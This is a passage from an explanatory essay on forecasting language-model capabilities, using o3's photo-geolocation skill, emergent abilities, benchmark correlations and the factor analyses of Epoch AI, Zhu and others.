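| Language understanding (the MMLU benchmark), DeepMind's Gopher | Under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing gives 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs, Google models | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

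The gaps between model sizes make some of these jumps look more sudden. The largest Gopher model is more than 45 times the size of the models that scored under 30%. Ruan and colleagues say of emergent abilities in general that a smooth but rapid rise can look like a break when only five models are spread over a huge range of sizes.

The addition scores are close to a smooth curve. A logistic curve against the logarithm of model size, drawn through 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, gives about 3% at 6 billion and 1% at 3 billion, which is roughly what the small models scored. However, nobody could have drawn this curve without the two higher scores. A forecaster who had seen only the models below 6 billion parameters would have known little more than that they could not add.

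Ganguli and colleagues make a separate point, which fits o3 better. Because people can ask these models about anything, an ability may stay unknown until somebody asks for it. For example, the makers of AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found they could get it to discuss any topic.

To illustrate this, the researchers had language models predict whether people who had been arrested would offend again, a task they thought nobody should give to a language model. They used records of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared the models with COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. When the description included the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared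 with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Without race in the description, the model's ratio was 1.5.

Accuracy on this task rose with model size, and the researchers do not report a sudden jump. Nobody knew about the ability because nobody had tried it. Their claim about unpredictability therefore covers two different situations, one in which a score shoots up and one in which there is no score. They are explicit that tasks nobody has measured are part of their thesis. (They add that a model's answer can be hard to predict even when the request is fixed. An assistant asked to say something offensive instead listed offences by other AI systems, and got some of the details wrong.)

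Someone who agreed with Ganguli and colleagues in early 2025 would have predicted that the next models would improve on schedule overall, that a few abilities would improve much faster, and that users would discover some of them only after release. These predictions fit what happened, but they would also have fit if o3 had become very good at identifying birdsong. Because the forecast is so broad, its success is only weak evidence for the view behind it. The forecast could still fail if people regularly predicted specific abilities in advance, and Ruan and colleagues say that they did. Their method needs scores from weaker models on the same task, so it cannot help with an ability that nobody has tested.

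### OpenAI had probably trained o3 on the task

Kang's argument, in a comment that Astral Codex Ten reprinted, starts from the fact that specialised systems can far outperform people if they have enough data. He thinks this has been clear since AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a top professional in 2016. "Enough" can mean ten thousand examples or billions, depending on the task.

He then points out that OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works especially well when a program can check the answer. Kang assumes that OpenAI used every such task it could find. His rule of thumb is that if you can think of a task whose answer is easy to verify, o3 was probably trained on it. If so, o3 should match specialised systems on every easily checked task, and its skill at geolocation should not change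 anyone's view of AI very much.

Geolocation suits this argument well because a photograph with coordinates supplies both a question and an answer, and the distance between the guess and the true place gives a finer score than right or wrong. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes the Stanford system that Kang cites, which was trained using this distance. During training, the model got partial credit for choosing map cells near the correct one. A cell whose centre was x kilometres further from the true location than the correct cell's centre had a weight of e^(−x/75), so a cell 75 km further away got 37% of full credit. The system placed 40.4% of its guesses on Street View scenes within 25 km of the true location, ranked in the top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players, and won all six of its games against a leading professional.

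Kang dates this system to 2022, but Haas and colleagues' preprint is from July 2023. His date seems about a year too early, unless he meant an unpublished version. Both dates are well before o3, so the discrepancy does not affect his argument.

Alexander found the argument persuasive. He agreed that the task would suit a developer because it is hard to do, easy to check and available in huge quantities, and might teach some reasoning that is useful elsewhere. He concluded that o3's skill might not be an example of general intelligence. But he also raised the best objection, that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did almost as well as the reasoning models on DeepGuessr. He expected these models to have had less training after the initial stage, probably not enough to include GeoGuessr.

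One commenter on Astral Codex Ten reported that when o3 is given a picture of a landscape near a road and no message, it tries to work out the location about a third of the time and often mentions GeoGuessr in its reasoning. The commenter took this as a sign of explicit training. Another replied that naming the place is a natural response to a picture sent without a question.

Another possibility is that o3 learned the skill from captions, which often include a photograph's location. This would be training in a sense, but OpenAI would not have had to choose geolocation as a target. The commenter on Astral Codex Ten whose team had tested GPT-4V and GPT-4o in 2024 suspected something like this, and thought a model trained on images and text together needs no special training for the task. If so, the skill comes from the same general training that produces the trend.

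Another reader proposed checking models whose training data are public, such as Molmo, to see whether the data contain GeoGuessr-style problems and whether the models can geolocate without them. The closest existing comparison the reader found was Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which had probably not been trained on such problems and scored about as well as an average person. This suggests that ordinary training gives a model some geolocation ability, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI's models became better than that.

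In early 2025, a forecaster who reasoned like Kang could have listed geolocation among the tasks with plentiful data and easily checked answers. Kang's explanation is the only one of the four that would have singled out geolocation. Taken literally, though, the rule predicts success on too many tasks. The answers to FrontierMath problems are easy to check, and GPT-5 still got three-quarters of them wrong. Developers have to collect the data as well as think of the task, and research-level mathematics problems are much scarcer than photographs with coordinates.

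Kang also predicted that "o4 will be even better" at easily checked tasks. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did worse than o3 on Goedecke's photographs. Kang could answer that OpenAI had stopped training on geolocation, but outsiders do not know whether it ever trained on geolocation or later stopped. Because the training data is secret, his explanation can account for success and failure equally well.

### The observers did not know what to expect

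"I don't think anyone predicted LLMs would be good at this," one reader wrote under Alexander's first post. Others disagreed. One said that large language models were bound to learn to locate photos once they could process images, because the internet is full of photos labeled with their locations. This reader cited PlaNet and PIGEON, and complained that people ignore research until they can try the result in ChatGPT. Another had expected the skill after testing Claude on pictures of remote mountains, which it located well but not spectacularly.

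One reader replied that they had never thought about how good o3 might be at GeoGuessr. They would have guessed that it was fairly good if someone had asked beforehand, but they couldn't test this because they already knew the answer. So they made new predictions with confidence ratings, including naming a chemical compound from a sketch of its structure (8 out of 10), estimating the nutritional content of a dish from a photograph (8) and working out where someone had made an audio recording (5).

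People noticed how good o3 was almost at once, not after two weeks, as Goedecke says. TechCrunch reported on 17 April 2025, the day after the release, that using it to work out where photographs were taken was already a viral trend.

Alexander drew a much larger conclusion from his own astonishment. Astral Codex Ten's account of his tests begins with a dispute about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any person. Some writers imagine it doing things that look like magic. More sober people reply that these things may be physically impossible, however intelligent the AI is. The first group answers that a chimpanzee might feel safe from humans up a tree because it could never foresee arrows, ladders or helicopters, and that we may be just as bad at judging what is impossible for something much cleverer than us.

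The sober side has a good reply, which is that humans, unlike chimpanzees, may be able to imagine things they cannot do. We can't build starships, but we tell stories about them, and nobody would be baffled if a superintelligence built one. The question is whether there are still "helicopters", which we could not conceive of, or only "starships", which we can describe but not make. Alexander wrote that he felt like the chimpanzee when he watched o3 locate photographs, and that this was the first time he felt he was getting real evidence on the question.

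Alexander had doubts even in that post. He had learned that o3 beat Sam Patterson only narrowly, and o3 seemed to use clues that people can understand, such as vegetation, rock and the colour of the sky. He was not sure whether these doubts reflected a more sensible view or just how anything feels once it has happened.

A reader called Alex Zavoluk went further, arguing that o3 did not even match the best humans. He said that ordinary people have no idea how good GeoGuessr players can get, and that Trevor Rainbolt can make five guesses in a row as good as o3's Nepal result, in a few seconds each, while talking about something else.

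Other readers made the feats seem less mysterious. A Master-level player explained that a flat, empty landscape is probably in the North American Great Plains, Kazakhstan, Mongolia or Patagonia, and that the grass in Alexander's picture matched only the Great Plains. Another reader, who had picked seeds for a living, could spend a few days with a plant and recognise it years later from a car on the motorway, at a distance of a hundred yards or more.

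Alexander thought the lesson still held. He had found a video in which Rainbolt identifies where pictures of nothing but blue sky were taken, though he could not tell how many failures it left out. If the skill is real, he argued, Rainbolt is as far above the rest of us as a helicopter engineer is above a chimpanzee. Anyone who failed to predict that a human could do this should expect to be even more surprised by a superintelligence.

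One commenter called this framing unreasonable, arguing that the average person could not have predicted electricity or the atomic bomb either, and that surprises of that size "happen all the time". The commenter added that professional GeoGuessr players alarmed nobody. On this view, if the gap between chimpanzees and humans is no bigger than the gap between most people and Rainbolt, one of those players, then a comparable gap between us and AI means life will go on as usual.

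The commenter is right that the human experts weaken the analogy. Their skill shows that most people badly underestimate how much a photograph reveals about where it was taken, which is a reason to distrust our sense of what is impossible. But millions of people play a game based on locating photographs well, and a machine that can locate any photograph is easy to imagine, so in Alexander's terms it is a starship.

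Another reader, replying to the seed-picker, gave a better argument for taking o3 seriously. People acquire rare skills like these through unusual circumstances, so each person has only a few. A single AI model could have many, and the combination would be superhuman even if no single skill was.

If observers' ignorance explains the surprise, a forecaster in early 2025 should have predicted the surprise without predicting an unusual jump in scores. People who knew the game or the rankings should also have been less surprised than others. The GeoBench and DeepGuessr tables fit this explanation well. The comments do too, although the readers who said they had expected the result said so only afterwards.

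### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations can be true at once. The formula for benchmark scores shows why, with one addition. Let s be the value of any training aimed at the task itself, in units of general capability. The expected score is then

σ(a(C + s − D)).

A forecaster might underestimate the model's general capability C, which is the mistake the trend should prevent. Kang's explanation is that people overlooked s. Zavoluk's is, in effect, that they overestimated the difficulty D because they didn't know humans could do the task. Ganguli and colleagues could add that nobody has a good estimate of a or D until scores start to rise.

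Suppose that the slope is 1 and a forecaster assumes C = 4, s = 0 and D = 6, which gives an expected score of 12%. The model then scores 50%. Either two units of special training or a true difficulty of 4 would explain this. We can't distinguish these explanations from that score alone, but other models' scores can help. If the task is easier than people thought, all models of similar general capability should do well on it, whereas special training helps only the models that had it. o1 and Gemini did about as well as o3, so people more likely misjudged the difficulty, unless several companies had trained their models on geolocation.

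That exception would also produce a general trend. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Scores rise together in both worlds, so the trend is compatible with Kang's explanation and may result from the practice he describes.

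Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. The second-largest pattern in its data, after general capability, distinguished models that were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and mathematics from the rest. The five models that showed this pattern most strongly were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI does not consider this strong evidence, because the pattern was only borderline significant.

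The real disagreements are over four questions:

- How much does one factor explain? Ruan and colleagues' first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation, but Epoch AI's accounts for only about half, in a set of newer and more varied benchmarks. The higher the true figure, the more a general score reveals about a task that nobody has tested.
- Can a forecaster extrapolate a single task? Ruan and colleagues say that weaker models' scores are enough to predict when performance will take off. Ganguli and colleagues say that specific abilities can appear without warning.
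- Do gains transfer to tasks that developers did not train for? In the deep world they do, and in the contingent world developers have to pay for each improvement separately. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on a really unusual benchmark follow general capability, but without seeing the training data it is hard to know what is unusual for a model.
- How much is one striking result worth? Kang thinks that o3's geolocation should hardly change anyone's mind, because OpenAI had probably trained for it. Alexander treated it as evidence about how strange a superintelligence would seem.

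## How well one general score predicts a model's result on another task

A general score is useful to a forecaster only if it helps predict results on tasks that were not used to calculate it. Researchers can test this on existing models by hiding a model's score on one benchmark and predicting it from the model's other scores. This is easier than forecasting because they don't have to guess how capable the next model will be.

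### Correlations, components and factors

The usual starting point is a correlation matrix, a table with a row and a column for every benchmark. Each cell gives the correlation between two benchmarks across the models tested on both. The correlation is 1 if the scores rise and fall exactly together, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it doesn't matter whether a rise from 90% to 95% is a bigger improvement than one from 50% to 55%.

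Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 15 or 17 (it gives both numbers). The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A benchmark therefore predicts results in another category almost as well as it predicts results in its own. Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair, and five models in random order will show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so the correlation for any single pair is less reliable than the median of more than a hundred pairs.

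When two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73, scores on one account for 53% (0.73²) of the variation in scores on the other, leaving 47% unexplained. With scores measured in standard deviations, the typical error in predicting one from the other is √(1 − 0.73²), or 0.68, compared with 1 for always guessing the average.

Using several benchmarks helps, but only up to a point. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, then the average of k of them accounts for this share of the variation in another one:

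R² = k r² / (1 + (k − 1) r).

With r = 0.73, the formula gives:

| Benchmarks in the average | Variation explained | Typical error (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.57 |
| 11 | 71% | 0.54 |
| No limit | 73% | 0.52 |

The average cancels out the quirks of the benchmarks that go into it, but it contains no information about the quirks of the target. However many benchmarks the forecaster adds, the share explained cannot exceed r. (These figures are approximate, since 0.73 is a median rank correlation and not the correlation of every pair.)

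Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which condenses the whole matrix. If every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component weights all the benchmarks equally and accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r) / k of the total variation. For 15 benchmarks and r = 0.73, that is 75%.

In Epoch AI's own component analysis, however, the first component accounted for only about half of the variation, which would correspond to an average correlation just under 0.5. The two analyses used different data. The component analysis included tests of operating a computer and understanding video, and left out benchmarks from before 2023 and models with fewer than eight scores. More varied tests and a shorter span of years would both lower the correlations.

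Epoch AI also estimated missing scores from the five most similar models. These estimates leave out whatever was unusual about the missing scores, so they probably make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

The weights that Epoch AI lists for the first component are all positive and fairly even, as one would expect of a general capability score. They range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

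Claude models stand out on the second, weaker component. It has large positive weights on four tests in which the model acts as an agent: The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35) and the Factorio Learning Environment (0.33). It has large negative weights on two vision tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models at the negative end all come from OpenAI.

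A forecaster could use the second component to adjust a prediction about photographs, since of two models with the same general score, the one nearer the vision end should do better. But this adjustment would not have predicted Bellingcat's finding that GPT-5 was much worse than o4-mini-high at locating holiday photographs, because GPT-5 and o4-mini are both among the five models at the vision end.

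Factor analysis is similar to component analysis but separates what benchmarks share from what is peculiar to each. In the one-factor version, a model's standardised score on a benchmark is

score = λf + e,

where f is the model's level on the shared factor, λ is the benchmark's loading (how strongly it depends on that factor), and e is everything specific to the benchmark, including noise. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, give a correlation of 0.72. The factor accounts for λ² of the variation in a benchmark, so even a loading of 0.8 leaves 36% to e.

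The number of factors the method finds depends on both the data and the researcher's rule for when to stop adding them. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites one study that found three factors in 29 models' results on 27 tasks and another that found eight in 60 models' results on 44 benchmarks. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it is larger than nearly all the factors found in random tables of the same size.

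### The effect of release dates and model size

A sample of models that spans several years exaggerates how closely benchmarks are related. Suppose scores on two tests are uncorrelated among models released at the same time, but developers improve their models on both tests every year. If the variance due to this shared trend is three times the variance among models of the same age, the two tests will have a correlation of 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75, across the whole sample, which is slightly higher than the median correlation Epoch AI found.

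Epoch AI gives examples from its data. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings may well differ more from other benchmarks' rankings.

The shared trend is real progress, and it is worth using to forecast a model two years ahead. But it did not help someone in April 2025 predict whether o3 would be better than Gemini at locating photographs, because the two models belonged to the same generation.

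Model size causes a similar problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that researchers borrowed factor analysis from the study of people, who have nothing like a parameter count. Size predicts language models' scores so strongly that the main factor largely measures size, which the developer already knows. Kearns proposes a two-stage statistical model in which size helps determine a language model's capabilities, and those capabilities determine its scores, apart from measurement error. On data from a public leaderboard of open models, this approach removed the main factor and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods like Ruan and colleagues' did.

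Zhu reports that in a plain factor analysis of Kearns's data, the main factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Subtracting the score that each model's size would predict lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula above, an average of similar tests could then explain at most 48% of the variation in another test's scores, down from 64%.

Developers rarely publish the size of frontier models, so Zhu used release date instead. The data came from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests every model in the same way. On 6 July 2026 it listed 548 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Zhu kept 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

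Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning that they imitate paid work or multi-step tasks with tools:

- GDPval, professional tasks on which judges compare models' answers in pairs
- Terminal-Bench v2.1, tasks in a computer's command line
- τ³-Banking, banking procedures that follow a set of rules
- τ²-Bench, conversations in which the model also has to use tools

The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, physics, long documents and following instructions.

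Parallel analysis, which compares the results with those from random data, supported a single factor. The first component accounted for 9.53 of the total variance of 12 across the twelve standardised benchmarks (79.4%), while random data would rarely exceed 1.79. The second accounted for 0.91, less than the 1.57 that random data could produce. Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was, because a single factor would account for all of the shared variation by definition. The first of the three accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation.

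Release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' levels on this first factor. Zhu then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis on the deviations from that line. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

Neither percentage is very firm. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so there may have been no fall at all. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, which left 89, the first share rose to 90.2% and the fall to 24.1 points. Using ranks in place of scores raised the first share to 94.5%. Zhu had set 15 points as the threshold for a substantial fall, partly because of a misreading of Kearns, and reports the 14.9-point result as a failure to reach it. (Zhu's file records show the plan saved 59 minutes before the leaderboard data, but Zhu deposited it publicly only later.)

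### Predicting a hidden benchmark

A dominant factor doesn't by itself tell a forecaster how large the errors will be. To measure them, Zhu used a procedure called leave-one-benchmark-out prediction:

1. Choose an economic benchmark as the target and set its scores aside.
2. Summarise each configuration's scores on the other eleven benchmarks, for example by averaging them.
3. Divide the 96 configurations into five groups. Use four groups to learn how the summary relates to the target score.
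4. Predict the target scores of the fifth group, compare them with the real ones, and repeat until each group has had its turn.

Zhu tried several summaries and four statistical methods for learning the relationship. The table shows the best method's result for each summary, averaged over the four economic benchmarks. The last column is based on the assumption that errors are normally distributed, so that 95% of cases lie within 1.96 standard errors of the prediction.

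| Information used | Variation explained | Error (standard deviations) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release timing and scale only | 46% | 0.741 | ±1.45 |
| Average of the other eleven scores | 77% | 0.474 | ±0.93 |
| Three factors | 81% | 0.433 | ±0.85 |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 80% | 0.438 | ±0.86 |
| First factor alone | 11% | 0.950 | ±1.86 |

The average correlation between Zhu's twelve benchmarks is 0.79, and putting r = 0.79 and k = 11 into the formula above gives 77.1%, the same as Zhu's result for the simple average. Agreement to the third digit is luck, but the closeness of the two results suggests that the simple average predicts about as well as a single common factor allows. Adding any number of similar benchmarks would not raise the result above about 79%.

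The first factor alone was a surprisingly poor predictor. Zhu mentions that the data only weakly determine its direction, so small differences in computation can change it. How well a single general score predicts therefore depends on how a researcher builds it, and here a plain average did much better.

An interval of ±0.93 standard deviations is wide. Suppose that models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the average predicts a score of 50%. The 95% interval runs from about 31% to 69%. A model predicted to be average could rank anywhere from the 18th to the 82nd percentile. Half of the time, though, the prediction will be within about 6 percentage points of the actual score.

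The interval matters more when someone compares two models. If model A's predicted score is half a standard deviation above model B's and the prediction errors are independent, a forecaster who picks A as the better model will be right about 77% of the time.

Part of the 77% of variation explained reflects the range of years in the sample. Release timing and scale alone explain 46%. The average of the other scores removes nearly 60% of the remaining squared error, so it does distinguish between contemporary models, but less well than the 77% figure suggests.

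Assuming a normal distribution may also make large errors look too rare. The three factors explained 88% of the variation in GDPval, which implies a typical error of about 0.35 standard deviations. One configuration, Grok 4.3 without reasoning, scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction, more than three times that error. In a normal distribution, a miss at least this large in either direction should happen about once in a thousand cases, and Zhu had only 96. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick scored furthest below their predictions.

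The test is easier than real forecasting in several ways. To predict one configuration's GDPval score, Zhu's program needs the GDPval scores of about 77 others, so it could not have predicted results on a task on which no model had been tested. Most predictions also use scores from models released after the one being predicted. The average used to predict each economic benchmark includes the other three, which are the most similar to it. Zhu did not run the harder test of hiding all four at once.

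The results also provide little evidence about tasks that involve images. MMMU-Pro, the only benchmark on the list that includes images, had scores for only 204 of the 548 configurations. Zhu left it out of the main analysis because including it would have reduced the 96 complete cases to at most 66. The remaining twelve benchmarks test text and code.

Two findings suggest that errors will be larger for tasks with images. Epoch AI's second component contrasts vision with agentic work, and Ho and colleagues name GeoBench as a benchmark their index predicts badly. If a photograph benchmark had a correlation of 0.5 with the other benchmarks, even a perfect measure of general capability could leave far more than half of the variation in the photograph benchmark unexplained. But nobody has run Zhu's procedure on geolocation, so the right interval for it is unknown.

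### Using more than one number

Using several scores instead of one reduces the prediction error, but only slightly. Zhu's three factors, which can be read as agentic work, academic knowledge and hard physics reasoning, narrow the prediction interval from ±0.93 to ±0.85. They reduce squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), and five factors reduce it by 0.059.

This gain appeared with the two linear statistical methods, which fitted best. With the two methods based on decision trees, the three factors predicted all four economic benchmarks less accurately than the average did, perhaps because 96 configurations were too few for these methods to learn from. With the linear methods, the three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, on average by slightly more than for the economic ones. The extra factors therefore capture something about the whole set of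 tests, and parallel analysis did not support a separate economic ability.

The 2026 four-axis extension of the ECI rates each model on four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark weights these abilities differently, and strength in one can offset weakness in another. Four axes predicted scores left out of the fit considerably better than one axis did.

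However, the comparison included people as well as models. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on doctoral-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single score can fit both patterns, so some of the improvement probably comes from including people. The data were also sparse, with scores for only 6% of the possible pairings. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new models tend to improve on their predecessors, because repeated runs otherwise produced different sets of axes. There is no axis for vision, and VPCT, a vision test in Epoch AI's second component, is among the abstract puzzles.

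#### Describing what a task demands

The ADeLe Team, whose members include Lexin Zhou and José Hernández-Orallo, objects to inferring abilities from tables of scores. If every model in a sample has an ability, or none does, that ability produces no differences between models, so factor analysis will not find it. The sets of models and tests also change every few months, and the factors change with them. The team argues that this is why different researchers find one, two or three factors.

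Another approach is to choose the abilities in advance. One team wrote scales for 18 demands that a question can make, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. Each question gets a level on every scale. A model's results on many questions show how its success rate falls as each demand rises. Researchers can use this profile to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly.

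The team tested this on 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. It measured accuracy by how often the predictions gave a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect predictions would score 1. The average score was 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for questions from unfamiliar tasks. For GPT-4o, the scores were 0.88 and 0.85.

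The small drop means the profiles carry over to tasks the model had not attempted in the data. Zhu's method can't do this because it needs other models' scores on the target benchmark. For a new task, a forecaster using demand profiles needs only the questions and someone to rate them.

But the measure shows only whether the predictions put questions in the right order. A method could do well on it and still predict that a model will get 40% of the questions right when it actually gets 70%. The team also published these figures to argue for adopting its own method, and the models they cover are now old. The team says it could extend the scales to images, but the published version is for language models.

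The team also makes a weaker argument against general scores, that it is inconsistent to say models have only one to three underlying abilities and also that their abilities are uneven. A general factor that accounts for half or even three-quarters of the variation leaves plenty of room for unevenness, which Zhu's interval of ±0.93 standard deviations measures.

The team used the demand profiles to check whether 14 benchmarks measure the abilities their designers claimed. Nine, including one called Reasoning, scored 0% on this check, and the best, SciBench, scored 40%. A forecaster who chooses a related benchmark by its name may therefore pick one with quite different demands from the target task.

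#### Testing something closer to the target

Forecasters can also use a model's results on a similar task instead of its general score. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, had a language model write questions for 43 occupations in GDPval. They tested ten models on these questions and compared the results with the models' GDPval scores for the same occupation. The average rank correlation was 0.67.

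General benchmarks also predicted GDPval scores, and the occupational questions did as well or better in most comparisons. Only seven of nine comparisons were statistically significant. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the average result is barely significant by itself. The main advantage of the occupational questions is their production cost, which Wan and colleagues estimate at less than $1,000, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's.

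Another of their results suggests that the style and scoring of questions can affect model rankings more than their subject does. For 20 work activities, they had both questions from real users and artificial questions written by a language model. The rankings from the two versions had an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.86 between rankings from the artificial questions for those activities and rankings from artificial questions for 20 different activities, which shared the same style and scoring method.

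Every correlation between benchmarks calls for caution, because it may come from a shared ability or from similar answer formats and scoring methods. Asking a model where a holiday photograph was taken differs from most leaderboard tests in both format and subject.

#### Looking at how models solve easy problems

Scores also lose their value once models get nearly everything right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tries to get more information from the transcripts, which record how a model reached its answers. The researchers selected questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly, then used only a new model's correct answers to these questions to estimate how well that model would do on harder ones in the same field.

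The most accurate method was to show a language model two correct transcripts and ask which came from the more capable model. The researchers calibrated these judgements on older models, then applied them to 16 newer ones. Across science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a simple baseline. These correspond to typical (root-mean-square) errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 units on a logistic capability scale similar to the ECI's.

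The baseline was easy to beat because it gave every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models, in effect assuming no progress. The researchers did not compare their method with a general index, which would have been a much stronger baseline. Their result shows that the transcripts contain information that saturated scores lack, but not that reading them is better than averaging a model's scores on other benchmarks.

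It is also unclear what the judge responds to. In one example, it compared two correct answers to a physics question and preferred the one with the fuller derivation, which came from the stronger model, but it missed an error in that derivation. The method works as long as better models write more thorough answers, even if the judge can't tell whether the reasoning is sound.

That relationship stopped holding in early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the sample appeared. In mathematics, the judge's average squared error was 0.24 for the three models that did not reason at length and 6.20 for the five that did. It underestimated all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. With a slope of 1, an underestimate of 2.5 units means predicting a score of 50% for a model that actually scores 92%. Across all eight models, the judge did slightly worse than the baseline that assumed no progress.

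Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the error for those five models only to 3.37. They came out in the same half-year as o3. The method had worked well in mathematics for models from late 2024, but it gave almost no indication of how good these five would be.

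## How well trends predict a future model's result on a given task

Tests on existing models, such as Zhu's, check only how a task's score changes with general capability. Researchers have argued about this relationship since 2022, because scores on some tasks seemed to stay flat and then rise sharply.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They plotted scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. On an emergent task, models do no better than guessing until compute passes some threshold, and then do much better. Many of the examples, including unscrambling words and transliterating phonetic symbols, come from BIG-Bench, a crowdsourced collection of more than 200 tasks.

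Repeated failures on a task can be a misleading guide to how a later model will do. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, using about eight times as much compute, later beat chance without the architectural changes they had proposed.

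Some prompting techniques also help only at large scale. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps improved its answers only once training compute reached about 10²³ operations. Wei and colleagues add that better training data can lower these thresholds.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a task has L steps, such as the digits of a sum, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the expected score is p^L. For a task with ten steps:

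| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

If a problem takes L steps and a model has probability p of getting each one right, a small increase in p raises the score by about L × p^(L−1) times that increase. With 10 steps, raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the score when p is 50%, 1.3 points when it is 80%, and 6.3 points when it is 95%. Small tests make the start of the curve look even flatter. A model that gets half the steps right solves an average of one problem in 1,024, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 problems.

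Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size when only exact answers counted. When they counted the wrong symbols in the same answers instead, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance.

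"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench. One requires the answer to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. Part of that 92% may reflect how many BIG-Bench tasks use these two rules. But on tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right answer.

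### What the scoring rule does not explain

An answer with nine correct digits out of ten is of little use to someone who needs a correct sum. For that person the jump is real, and the scoring argument is useful mainly because it shows what to measure beforehand. If successive models get 80%, 90% and then 95% of the steps right, a forecaster can extrapolate that series and convert the result into a chance of complete success, p^L. This requires partial-credit scores from weaker models and fairly independent errors. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than p^L.

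Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as an explanation for the jumps. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models gave steadily more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance, but this did not let them predict at what model size the scores would rise. They also pointed out that jumps occur on classification tasks, where the model makes a single choice and doesn't have to get a long string exactly right.

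*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps under continuous scoring too. The researchers used MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese, to test models at intermediate stages of training. The probability of the correct answer began to rise only after the model's loss (its average error in predicting text) had fallen below a certain level. The Brier score improved earlier, but was no better than random guessing until the loss reached the same level. Models that were only learning to spread their guesses evenly would show this early improvement.

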